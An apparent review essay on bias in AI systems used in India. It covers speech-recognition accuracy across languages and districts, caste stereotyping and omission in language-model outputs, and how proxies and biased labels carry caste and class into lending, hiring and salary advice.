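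In *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) recruited about 5,100 people in 356 districts and balanced the sample by education and other factors. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was more than five points higher for people with no schooling than for graduates, while the other leading systems showed little difference. Education isn't the same as income, but this suggests the size of a social gap depends on the system as well as who takes part.

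The transcripts may also favour Indic Conformer, one of the systems under test. To save time, *Voice of India* used speech recognisers to draft the transcripts, which native speakers then corrected in several rounds. Indic Conformer produced the drafts for Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. Checkers may leave the wording of a plausible draft unchanged, which would inflate Indic Conformer's score because its output would be compared partly with its own wording.

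The scores fit this suspicion. Indic Conformer beat Gemini 3 Pro in all four languages for which it wrote the draft transcripts and lost to it in all 11 others. But the team may have chosen Indic Conformer for those four languages because it was already good at them. Scoring the models on a sample that people had transcribed from scratch would settle the question.

*Vimarsha* also has ties to the developers of two systems it tested. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the same institute, built Indic Conformer, and Sarvam employees co-wrote the paper. A separate group in Bengaluru provides a useful check because it found similar leaders in Hindi. In Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues' *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with a WER of 12.3%, followed by Indic Conformer and a newer Sarvam system, both at 13.1%.

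*Voice of India* keeps most of its recordings private so that developers cannot tune their systems to them. It found that models with good scores on FLEURS, a public test, often did much worse on the *Voice of India* test. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), AI4Bharat and Josh Talks launched a broader evaluation platform under the same name in August 2026 that also covers language models and document processing.

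### Why accepting several spellings changes the results

If a speaker says "show my passbook balance" and the system writes "pass book", the ordinary word error rate (WER) is 50%, counting one wrong word and one added word out of four, although any reader would accept the transcript. Such mismatches are far more common in Indian languages because English loanwords have no fixed spelling in Indian scripts, and writers of Malayalam, for example, can often choose whether to join or separate words.

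Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, proposed a fix that the *Voice of India* team later adopted. A language model lists the acceptable forms of each word or phrase, native speakers correct the lists, and the evaluation compares the system's output with the closest valid combination. This cut the Canary model's WER from 13.2% to 8.9% in Hindi and from 30.1% to 16.0% in Malayalam. The gap between the two languages shrank from 16.9 points to 7.1, so more than half of it had come from spelling and word division.

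Rankings can change because systems spell words differently, and scoring against a single reference transcript favours the system whose spellings happen to match the transcriber's. In Tamil, Sarvam's Saarika had a slightly lower ordinary WER than Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 44.1% to 44.4%. When the researchers accepted other valid forms, Gemini had the lower error rate, at 21.5% to Saarika's 23.5%.

Such reversals are less likely where spelling is more settled. Pulikodan and colleagues asked 1,062 people in 102 districts to describe pictures in Hindi and had three people transcribe each recording independently. All three transcripts matched exactly for only 0.6% of the recordings. Using three transcripts instead of one lowered the average WER of ten systems from 24.8% to 17.8% but did not change the systems' ranking.

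A scorer can also be too lenient and count real mistakes as correct. In *Voice of India*, Gemini 3 Flash generated the acceptable variants and then removed the ones it classed as invalid, although it was one of the systems being tested. If it tends to accept wording that a Gemini model would produce, both Gemini models benefit. Pulikodan and colleagues used only human transcripts. They checked the combined transcripts for 242 recordings by ear and found that 241 were correct.

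### An audit of psychiatric interviews

Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, tested eight speech recognition systems on 162 recordings of psychiatric interviews in English, Hindi and Kannada. Staff at a public hospital made the recordings on Android phones in ordinary wards and consulting rooms. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best, with a word error rate of 14.2% in English, 18.5% in Hindi and 35.0% in Kannada. OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of 98.6% in Kannada.

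Saarika 2.5 made far more errors in the clinic than on a general benchmark. Its WER was 6.2% in Hindi and 16.4% in Kannada in *Voice of India*, but 39.0% and 54.4% in Kumar and colleagues' clinical interviews. Background noise, long recordings and patients' hesitant speech probably all contributed. Kumar and colleagues also used a single reference transcript, which inflates the figures, especially for Kannada, because alternative spellings count as errors. But spelling cannot explain the worst failures. Google's speech-to-text service left out a median of 84% of the words in the Kannada interviews, while Saarika added many words nobody had said. An invented sentence in a psychiatric record could mislead a doctor who reads it later.

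The researchers published a full breakdown by speaker group only for Saarika. Its median word error rate was 56.8% for patients and 50.5% for clinicians, and it made more errors on patients' speech in all three languages. Patients gave shorter and more broken answers, and may have sat further from the phone. The recordings include 110 patients but only seven clinicians, so a few clinicians with clear voices could account for part of the gap.

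The results by gender are less consistent. Men had a higher error rate than women overall (51.0% against 47.3%), but in Hindi the rate was 56.2% for women and 46.5% for men. The Whisper-based systems also did worse with women in Hindi, by 2 to 10 points. Among clinicians, the rate was 65.6% for men and 48.4% for women, but with only seven people, the difference may reflect individual voices.

Education seemed to matter too, with a WER of 43.2% for patients without a degree and 37.6% for graduates. Much of this difference may come from language. Patients who left school after the primary years appeared in 36% of the Kannada recordings and none of the English ones, and Saarika was much worse at Kannada. The gap was about five points within Kannada and two within Hindi, while in English graduates had a slightly higher error rate.

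### Is a language average meaningful?

If a bank wants one speech system for a national Kannada helpline, a national average weighted by population estimates how often the system will misunderstand a typical caller. The same average is a poor guide to any particular place. In *Vimarsha*, Indic Conformer's word error rate was 54.9% in Koppal and 52.2% in Gadag, in northern Karnataka, but 18.2% in Hassan, in the south. A sample split evenly between Koppal and Hassan would average 36.6%, far from the rate in either district. If three-quarters of the speakers came from Hassan, the average would fall to 27.4% without any change in the system.

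Error rates can also differ between varieties counted as the same language. The Indian census counts Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi as forms of Hindi, but Sarvam Audio's error rates for them were about four times its 5.0% rate for Hindi.

Replacing language averages with district averages would create a different problem, because the district samples are small. The Kannada field recordings in *Vimarsha* amount to 2.1 hours from 209 people in 22 districts, or about ten speakers and six minutes of speech per district. If individual speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of ten speakers has a standard error of 15 ÷ √10, or 4.7 points. This is much smaller than the 37-point difference between Koppal and Hassan, and the high rates in neighbouring Gadag and Dharwad also suggest a real regional pattern. The researchers think that contact with Urdu and Marathi may have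 shaped the northern dialects. But with hundreds of districts, chance will partly decide which rank first and last, so the exact ends of the 4% to 44% range in *Voice of India* are less reliable than the broad pattern.

The 139 clusters in *Voice of India* are a sensible compromise. They average 264 speakers each, which on the same assumption gives a standard error of about 0.9 points. They also follow dialect boundaries more closely than states do, so they could separate northern from southern Karnataka. Multilingual clusters would still need larger samples, since their speakers would be divided among several languages.

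## Caste stereotypes and omissions in language models

A language model that writes fluent Hindi or English can still depict castes unfairly. It can stereotype a group, for example by giving every Dalit character a cleaning job, or leave the group out. A stereotype can appear in a single answer, but an omission is visible only across many answers, because no single wedding story has to feature a Dalit family.

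Tests for stereotypes also differ in how the prompt conveys caste. Bias is called explicit if it appears when the prompt names a caste, and implicit if it appears when the prompt only hints at a caste through a surname or a custom. In psychology, implicit bias means an unconscious attitude, but for language models the term refers only to how the prompt conveys caste. Developers train models to be careful around the names of social groups, but that training may not extend to hints.

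### Who appears in the stories

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of omission. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories in English about births, weddings and deaths in Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan. Half the prompts asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers used government lists to sort the castes in these 3,600 stories into the four official categories. In the other 3,600, they identified the religion from details such as a mosque or Vedic chants.

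When each request started afresh, General castes were over-represented in every state. Their share of birth stories exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha, the smallest gap, and by 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In stories about deaths, the gap ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Each figure is based on about 100 stories, so chance alone would rarely shift it by more than ten points.

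The direction of these gaps is more certain than their size. The researchers cite the 2011 census for every category's population share, but that census did not count OBCs separately. If their estimate of the General share in Uttar Pradesh is ten points too low, the General category's true excess in birth stories is 44 points.

Hindus were over-represented in the stories for all three rituals in all four states. Muslims, who make up about 14% of India's population, were nearly absent.

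The researchers then tested whether a small change to the prompt would help by showing the model its earlier stories and asking for "another" story or "a different" one. Asking for another birth story reduced the overrepresentation of General castes in all four states, and in Rajasthan and Odisha it left them below their share of the population. Even with these prompts, General castes could exceed their population share by 43 points in birth stories from Uttar Pradesh and by 26 points in wedding stories from Tamil Nadu. The religious mix hardly changed except in Odisha, where the share of tribal religions rose but that of Islam barely did.

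Some of the added variety was superficial. The Odisha stories often called people "tribal" without naming a tribe, and 18.2% of the caste names in that state's stories appeared to be invented, compared with 2.4% in Uttar Pradesh. The model also wrote about far more marriages between caste categories than really occur. Seth and colleagues compared the rate with what would happen if the model drew the bride's and groom's categories independently:

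share of mixed marriages = sum of p × (1 − p) over all categories, where p is each category's share

If three categories made up 30%, 50% and 20% of the population and couples formed at random, 62% of couples would be mixed. The model's rates of mixed couples were close to those predicted in this way. The researchers concluded that the model was probably inserting different caste labels into much the same story.

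### The winner-take-all conjecture

Seth and colleagues suggest that a model can turn a modest majority in its training data into near-total dominance in its output. If 60% of the wedding stories in the data were Hindu, a model that reproduced those proportions would write 60 Hindu weddings out of 100. A model that always chose the likeliest option would write 100. Intermediate cases are possible too. One simple way to represent them is to raise each share to a power, k, and rescale:

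new share = pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With k = 4, a 60% majority becomes 84%, and with k = 10 it becomes 98%. If models amplify majorities in this way, adding data about a minority would have little effect on the output until the minority was close to being the largest group.

The researchers' main evidence for amplification is the near-absence of Muslims. Wikipedia and similar sources contain plenty of text about Indian Muslims, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But OpenAI does not publish its training data, and English-language text about rituals in Rajasthan may greatly overrepresent the state's Hindus. General castes are a minority of Indians, so amplification can explain their dominance in the caste results only if they already appeared most often in the training text.

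The researchers left the model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours likely tokens, at 1. The software therefore picked tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so any amplification must already have been present in those probabilities. It could have come from the later training on ratings, if raters preferred typical stories. Researchers could check this by comparing an open model's stories before and after that stage, using a model whose training data is public.

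GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, provides some anecdotal evidence of a different kind of omission in newer models: Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to polish an email from "Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher", Gemini deleted the word "Dalit". Claude kept the word in one professional biography and deleted it from another, while Grok was more likely to keep it. The article doesn't report how many times each prompt was run, so it can't be used to estimate how often such deletions happen.

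### Surnames, customs and other cues

Most tests of implicit bias use names, which are imperfect signals. Sameer can be a Hindu or a Muslim name, and Kumar is common across many castes. A surname can also reveal a person's region and religion, so a model that treats two surnames differently may be responding to something other than caste.

The test in *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) replaces names with "Person A" and "Person B", described by characteristics such as wearing a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins. The researchers took 140 candidate cues from a database of common associations and asked people which group, if any, each one suggested. They kept the 60 on which people substantially agreed, covering caste, religion, region, age, gender and socioeconomic status.

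They inserted these cues into questions from BBQ, a widely used American bias test, and BharatBBQ, an Indian adaptation that covers caste. A typical prompt describes two people, puts them in a situation and asks which of them did something bad or good. In the ambiguous version, the prompt does not contain the answer, so the model should reply "unknown". The score for these questions works out as:

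bias score = (stereotyped answers − opposite answers) ÷ all questions

If 70 of a model's 100 answers follow the stereotype, 10 go against it and 20 are "unknown", the model scores 0.60. A model scores zero if it always answers "unknown" or if its guesses follow the stereotype as often as they go against it.

The average caste score across eight open-weight models was 0.60, ranging from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B. Socioeconomic status came second at 0.43, and gender had the lowest score. Two of the three closed models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.23) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.15), did much better on caste. The closed models were tested on only 600 questions across all six dimensions, which is too few to rank those two against each other. When the cues were replaced with irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, the open-weight models answered correctly at least 93% of the time,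 so the cues caused the errors.

The caste cues are the weakest part of the test. Only ten people, all based in India, judged them, and the researchers did not record the judges' castes. Six cues remained, three for Brahmins and one each for Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Dalits. The Dalit cue, "is outcast", nearly names the group, but "outcast" also means anyone whom others have rejected. A model might link an outcast to a theft for reasons unrelated to caste, and the blue-pen control cannot rule this out. The 0.60 may therefore overstate caste bias. The same problem affects socioeconomic status, whose cues include "is homeless".

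### What the other tests found

*DECASTE* (2025), by Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, tested nine models with surnames and with caste names. In the surname task, the model divided a list of words between two people, for example by assigning jobs such as "dentist", "financial analyst" and "manual scavenger" to either Usha Bansal or Pinki Ahirwar. (Manual scavenging, the removal of human waste by hand, is illegal in India but persists.) In the caste-name task, the model invented two people from named castes and gave each a role, such as leading prayers or sweeping up after a festival.

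GPT-4o scored 0.72 with surnames and 0.74 with caste names when one person in the pair was from the top three varnas and the other was a Shudra or Dalit. The surname score means it assigned 86% of the words in line with the stereotype. Pairs within the top three varnas produced scores of 0.36 and 0.42, so the models also distinguished between ranks within this group. GPT-4o's high score may be partly because it drafted the lists of stereotyped words, which people then reviewed.

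*FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan et al., 2025) covered many more groups: 24 castes, 19 tribes, 12 religions and 30 regional identities. With help from sociologists, the researchers produced 20,000 scenario templates and tested 14 models on them. The models had to choose the more plausible of two scenarios, choose the person responsible for an event, or write freely. The researchers paired bad events with good ones to distinguish models that pick Dalits for everything from models that pick them only for crimes. In crime scenarios, the models chose the Dalit version nearly 70% of the time and the Brahmin version less than 35%. Stereotyping was strongest in free writing.

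In *IndiCASA*, G S, S and colleagues (2025) found much weaker effects. They had seven small open-weight models fill the blank in sentences such as "[MASK] family lived in a luxurious mansion". A second model, trained on 2,575 expert-checked sentences, then classified each completion as stereotyped or the reverse. About 53% to 63% of the caste completions were stereotyped, where 50% would be neutral. Most of the models showed more bias on disability than on caste. Random mistakes by the classifier would pull the results towards 50%. The paper's text and its results table give different bias scores for the same models, so small differences between models are unreliable.

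| Test | How caste enters | Model's task | Caste result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECASTE, surnames | Surname | Divide words between two people | 0.72 (GPT-4o) |
| DECASTE, explicit | Caste name | Give two people roles | 0.74 (GPT-4o) |
| FairI Tales | Caste name | Choose a scenario or person, or write freely | Dalits chosen in nearly 70% of crime scenarios |
| IndiCASA | The model supplies it | Fill a blank | 0.05 to 0.25, converted to the same scale |
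| ImplicitBBQ | Custom or background | Answer a question or say "unknown" | 0.60 (open-weight average) |

The results of *DECASTE* and *ImplicitBBQ* seem to conflict on whether hinting at a group produces more bias than naming it. In *DECASTE*, GPT-4o's scores are almost equal in the two cases. In *ImplicitBBQ*, the average score across all six dimensions rises from 0.05 when the prompt names the groups to 0.31 when it hints at them.

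Most of the disagreement probably comes from the option to say "unknown". In *ImplicitBBQ*, the open-weight models gave an answer other than "unknown" to 13% of the ambiguous questions that named groups and 73% of those that used cues. Dividing each score by the share answered gives about 0.4 in both cases. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that cues mainly stop models from abstaining, and that the models' guesses lean towards stereotypes whether groups are named or cued. *DECASTE*'s surname task requires the model to assign every word, so it has no similar way to abstain. Two Llama 2 models declined the explicit task but scored 0.62 and 0.30 on the surname task.

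*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that models refuse to give negative traits to marginalised groups but freely give positive ones to privileged groups. Examples from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate fit this pattern. Asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, Grok, Gemini and Claude all chose dominant-caste surnames such as Sharma. Asked who was cleaning the sewage, Gemini and Grok both answered "Rajesh Kumar", a name with no clear caste. But this caution was inconsistent. For a manual scavenger, Grok suggested "Ramesh Valmiki", whose surname is linked to communities forced into that work. The Center also reports that GPT-5 often completed a sentence about a sewage cleaner with "Dalit" and usually answered "Brahmin" when asked who is clever.

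### What prompts can correct

Vedula and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. A safety prompt told the model to avoid stereotypes and to answer "unknown" if the information was insufficient. It reduced the average implicit bias of the open-weight models by 59%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it by 57%, and giving five worked examples reduced it by 79%. In these models' average scores, caste bias fell less than bias on the other dimensions.

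| Dimension | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caste | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Age | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Region | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The paper reports that caste bias with worked examples was still more than four times the level of any other dimension, but in its detailed results the caste score is only about 2.7 times the score for age, the next highest. The caste score is also an average across models that differed widely. With worked examples, caste bias almost disappeared in some models but persisted in others. The score was 0.56 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.08 for Qwen3-32B and 0.01 for the much smaller Phi-4-mini, while all three closed models scored 0.03 or less.

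Part of the improvement may have little to do with fairness. The worked examples came from the test itself and could teach a model when "unknown" counts as the correct answer, and the safety prompt gives this rule explicitly. Similarly, when Nawale and colleagues added a "none of the above" option, all the models they tried declined to choose more often. In the same test, asking for reasoning made Gemma-27B decline considerably more often and Mixtral slightly less often, but had no effect on the Llama models.

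A developer can easily add an instruction or a few examples to every conversation. But examples that teach a model to answer "unknown" don't obviously help when someone asks for a wedding story, because the model has to choose a family to write about.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues suggest that progress on caste bias lags because developers concentrate on whatever the popular benchmarks measure. In every model they tested, stereotyping was strongest for the biases that researchers have studied least, including caste. The low gender scores in *ImplicitBBQ* are consistent with this explanation, since gender is the most studied dimension. If it is right, caste bias should fall once developers start testing for it routinely.

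### Do these tests show harm in use?

People rarely ask a chatbot whether Person A or Person B is the criminal. A critic can argue that such questions force a guess the model would never need to make in practice, and that real requests contain relevant facts. *ImplicitBBQ* partly supports this. When the prompt contained the answer, caste scores with cues fell to between 0.03 and 0.14, so the models mostly followed the evidence. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which studies how researchers measure stereotypes across languages and includes caste items, warns against using its scores to choose a model for deployment or to call any model fair.

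The objection is weaker against the studies of omission. A request for a story about a wedding in Rajasthan is close to something a user might type, and that user would receive the story itself. If Muslim and Dalit families hardly ever appear in it, the output already contains the representational harm. Many practical requests are also ambiguous, because users who want advice or a recommendation seldom supply every relevant fact.

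The best reply is to test tasks that people actually give to models. Nawale and colleagues had models advise people, such as an employee who kept arriving late, and varied only the person's stated identity. Another model compared the answers for helpfulness, depth and tone, and its ratings matched those of human judges more than 90% of the time on a sample of 250. People with some identities consistently received more detailed and sympathetic advice than people with others.

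SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kriti Mahajan used GPT-4o to generate financial advice for invented Indians without specifying their wealth. In the model's answers, men started with 60.1% more resources than otherwise identical women. This result concerns gender, but 7,020 of the prompts also stated a caste, so the same method can test whether a caste label changes the advice.

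*Sima AIunty* (2026) tested matchmaking, where caste often matters in real life. Models rated possible marriage partners from the viewpoint of a person of a stated caste from a traditional family, and their ratings varied with caste. The models might have been playing the role they were given, since such a person may well prefer a partner of the same caste, so the researchers told them to ignore caste and reject biased viewpoints. The ratings still varied with caste. In Llama, the same-caste bonus shrank, but candidates from castes closer in rank still did better than those from more distant ones. All three experiments examined only the models' outputs, so they show unequal treatment but not how it would affect people who relied on the answers.

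## How proxies and biased records carry caste and class into decisions

Lenders and employers can score people without recording anyone's caste. That suggests a simple defence, that the system never sees caste and so cannot discriminate by it. In full, the argument runs:

1. The data contains no caste column.
2. Without that column, the system has no information about caste.
3. Without information about caste, the system cannot discriminate by caste.

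An employer can easily delete the caste column from its data, but other features can act as proxies, meaning that they still reveal caste. A system with no information about caste at all could hardly discriminate by it, because every caste would receive about the same average score.

Suppose one in six job applicants belongs to a Scheduled Caste (SC), which is about the national share. The table shows one applicant's case after the employer deletes the caste column. All the figures are invented.

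| What the form still shows | SC applicants who fit | Other applicants who fit | Chance that this applicant is SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 17% |
| Surname is Kumar | 30% | 15% | 29% |
| Went to a village government school | 60% | 20% | 55% |
| Lives in a particular postcode | 40% | 10% | 83% |
| Father is a casual labourer | 25% | 5% | 96% |

Each clue multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two shares. The odds start at 1 to 5, and the four clues multiply them by 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives 120 to 5, or a 96% chance. The father's occupation is the strongest clue, but alone it would raise the chance only to 50%. Deleting the surname as well would still leave a 92% chance. The 96% figure holds only if the clues are independent within each group. In practice they overlap, since neighbours often attend the same school, so the true figure would be lower.

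Surnames vary in how much they reveal about caste. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash assigned 75.3% of the people in Bihar's land records to the correct one of four caste categories, but only 57.7% of village heads in Rajasthan. Many Bihar surnames, such as Paswan, indicate a single caste, and the model correctly classified 93.3% of the Scheduled Caste landholders there.

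A system will use these clues if they help to predict the recorded outcome, because training gives weight to any feature that does. If past recruiters turned Dalits away, a postcode where many Dalits live will help to predict rejection.

Hiding surnames may therefore achieve little. The India Forum's *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* (2026) cites a 2021 government-commissioned report that recommended hiding candidates' surnames from interview panels for India's civil service. The essay argues that screening software can infer caste from address, school and father's occupation, but does not measure this in any system that Indian employers use.

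### When a proxy is also a good predictor

A lender that deleted every feature related to caste would have almost none left. Income is related to caste, but it also affects whether someone can pay the instalments. One useful test is whether a feature still predicts repayment among people of the same caste.

Suppose 90% of General borrowers and 80% of SC borrowers repay, wherever they live. SC borrowers make up 80% of postcode A and 10% of postcode B, so the repayment rates are 82% in A and 89% in B. A model that uses postcode but not caste will give lower scores to everyone in A, including General borrowers, although the address makes no difference to repayment. Suppose floods in A then reduce repayment by five points in both groups. The gap between the postcodes grows to 12 points, of which five reflect a real local risk and seven reflect caste.

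A lender could separate the effect of postcode from that of caste by training the model with caste included, so that the postcode's weight reflects only differences within a caste. It would then score every applicant using the same caste value. This requires caste records, which most lenders don't have.

A feature that predicts repayment can still pass on discrimination. The India Forum reports that Indian IT employers pay Scheduled Caste staff about 25% less than equally qualified people doing similar work. Lower income leaves a borrower less money for instalments, whatever the reason, so The India Forum goes too far in arguing that the lower pay is unrelated to a person's own creditworthiness. Income does predict repayment here, but using it extends an employer's discrimination to the loan. Statistical methods can measure both effects but can't determine who should bear the burden. A lender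 can at least check whether some other feature predicts repayment equally well with a smaller gap between castes.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Proxies let a model separate groups, but whether this makes it more accurate depends on the label, the outcome its developers chose for it to predict. Label bias occurs when the label is a distorted record of what matters.

The standard example comes from the United States, where Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019 examined a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The model was meant to find people with complex medical needs, but it predicted their future medical spending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that unequal access to care made white patients more likely to seek treatment than equally sick Black patients, and so to cost more. If one patient costs $10,000 a year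 and an equally ill patient who cannot reach a specialist costs $7,000, a model that predicts both sums perfectly will still rank the first patient higher.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. An auditor who compared its predictions with the recorded costs would have found nothing wrong. The bias appears only when someone takes Black and white patients to whom the model gave the same score and compares their health on a separate measure, such as their number of chronic conditions.

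Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that predicting a more direct measure of medical need made the selection fairer and more accurate. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, they studied only one algorithm at one academic medical centre. But any institution that records its own activity more carefully than what it cares about can easily repeat the mistake.

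### Lending

India's credit bureaus score formal borrowing, which leaves many people with thin credit files. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), women take part less in formal credit. Much of their financial activity takes place through self-help groups (small savings and lending circles), chit funds (rotating savings schemes) or accounts in male relatives' names. A model that treats a missing record as a bad one will mark down a woman who has repaid her self-help group for years.

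Phone data can fill the gap, but it can also be a proxy for class. A cheap handset or small, irregular top-ups may indicate a low income more reliably than they indicate a habit of missing payments. A lender could apply the within-group test here too, by checking whether top-ups still predict repayment among people with the same income.

The label can also be distorted, because whether people default depends partly on the terms they receive. If a lender charges borrowers from one neighbourhood more interest, more of them will default, and the new records will appear to justify the higher rate.

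The thin files are well documented, and the American credit study described earlier traced about half of a gap in accuracy to differences in the files. Models in India could plausibly also refuse creditworthy applicants from some castes more often than others, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that no deployed system in the country has published performance data broken down by caste, so nobody can say how many creditworthy Dalits these models turn away.

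### Hiring and surnames

A hiring model usually learns from recruiters' past decisions, which reflect applicants' ability only indirectly. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon abandoned a model that had learned from mostly male hires and penalised résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club".

In 2007 Thorat and Attewell sent identical applications to more than 500 Indian companies under different surnames. According to The India Forum, applicants with Dalit surnames got callbacks at about two-thirds the rate of those with upper-caste surnames. Software trained on such decisions would probably reproduce the recruiters' discrimination, but this has not yet been shown for Indian hiring tools.

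A large language model can screen résumés without training on a company's past hires, and researchers can test it by swapping names. Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, gave two OpenAI models 12 engineering résumés at a time and asked for the best three. They randomly assigned SC surnames to four résumés, Scheduled Tribe (ST) surnames to four and other surnames to the remaining four. Without bias, candidates with other surnames would have won about 33% of the places over 1,000 rounds, but they won 84% with GPT-3.5 and 64% with GPT-4.

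Zaveri and Shah then gave the models three earlier hires, one from each group, before asking again. The share fell to 43% and 37%. The models may have evaluated the résumés more fairly, or they may have copied the pattern of one hire per group. With three places and three groups, copying alone would bring the share close to a third.

Newer models have produced different results. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four open-weight models score résumés for 14 Indian jobs, with each résumé submitted under 80 names. They found no statistically significant link between SC or ST surnames and either scores or shortlisting. Some pairs of names received very different scores. For an orthopaedic surgeon's post, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave "Rahul Damor" 30 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70 on the same weakened résumé. But the researchers chose these pairs after seeing the results, and some differences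 went the other way.

The surname lists may also have hidden a real effect. The examples of reserved-category surnames include Nadar and Yadav, which belong mainly to Other Backward Classes (OBC) communities. Mixing such names into the SC and ST group would shrink any measured difference between the groups.

The two studies' results may differ because Zaveri and Shah made the models choose between people, while Roy and colleagues mostly had them score one person at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested that explanation with American names signalling race and gender. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, some asking for ratings and others for yes-or-no decisions or rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. In the rankings, being listed first helped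 a candidate about as much as belonging to any group.

The age of the models is therefore a more likely explanation than the format. The job may also matter, because Zaveri and Shah described a role with "open ended requirements", which gave the models little other information to use, whereas Roy and colleagues listed the qualifications.

There is similar evidence for class. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Algorithmic Inheritance*, collected 72,000 ratings of 600 American and Thai surnames from GPT-4o-mini. Thai law requires each family to have its own surname, so a name there can signal a particular lineage. Names from historically prominent Thai families raised perceived intelligence by 0.66 points on a ten-point scale, and names of the very rich raised it by 0.62. Stating the person's qualifications removed most of the bias, but less when the qualifications were weak. But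 in the United States, elite names lowered the ratings for entry-level jobs by about half a point.

### Caste labels in salary advice

Models also influence pay before an employer sees an applicant, because people ask them what salary to request. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) wrote 39,150 prompts for *RupeeBias* in which an Indian technology worker asks about salaries, raises, job offers or freelance prices. They changed only the worker's stated identity, such as caste or religion. Across nine models, the answers differed by 20.2% on average, roughly the gap between ₹900,000 and ₹1,100,000.

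This average needs careful reading because it counts every difference as positive, whichever group received more. A model that wavered at random would score well above zero. Nair and colleagues therefore also measured whether the same groups kept coming out ahead, on a scale from 0 (no consistent order) to 1 (the same order every time). For caste, in English:

| Model | Average difference between castes | Consistency of the order |
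|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 0.15 |
| Sarvam 105B | 38.3% | 0.09 |

Sarvam 105B had the largest differences but no statistically detectable ranking of castes, so its advice looks more unstable than prejudiced. Unstable advice can still cost someone money, but the losses would not consistently fall on one caste. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller differences, but they favoured the same castes somewhat more often.

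### Dialect and style

Writing style can reveal a person's background even when their name does not. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) interviewed Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, who gave ten open-weight models the same sentences in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how strongly each model linked the writer with words such as "reliable" or "irresponsible" when judging a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Including two Nigerian varieties helps separate the effect of a dialect's prestige from that of the speaker's race.

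The experiment used 260 sets of sentences and produced over half a million scores. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Abdullah says ordinary tests miss this bias because it lies in the probabilities the models assign to words, not in the text they write. The bias could still affect a decision if software used those probabilities as scores, or if two applicants were otherwise nearly equal.

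*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that bias against African American English grew when models compared two tweets directly. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Llama-3.1 70B consistently assigned dialect speakers to jobs that need less education. Both studies found more bias when the prompt named the dialect, but *ImplicitBBQ* found the opposite for caste and other group cues.

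The closest Indian evidence comes from Rao and colleagues, who had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 score 100 Indian and 100 British job interviews. Swapping caste-linked names in the Indian transcripts had no significant effect. Yet with all names removed, the Indian transcripts scored lower than the British ones on every measure, even after the researchers accounted for vocabulary and sentence length. The gap may come from a bias against Indian English or from other differences between the groups. The Indian interviewees were all students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while half of the British group were 30 or older. Human interviewers' scores for the same transcripts would help separate the two explanations.

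### Policing

Police records depend on where officers looked as well as where crimes happened. Context's *Racist, sexist, casteist* reports that official Indian data show higher rates of arrest, charge and imprisonment for Muslims, Dalits and Indigenous people. It is impossible to tell from those rates alone how much is due to biased policing and how much to differences in offending. A model trained to predict arrests would count the effects of both as crime.

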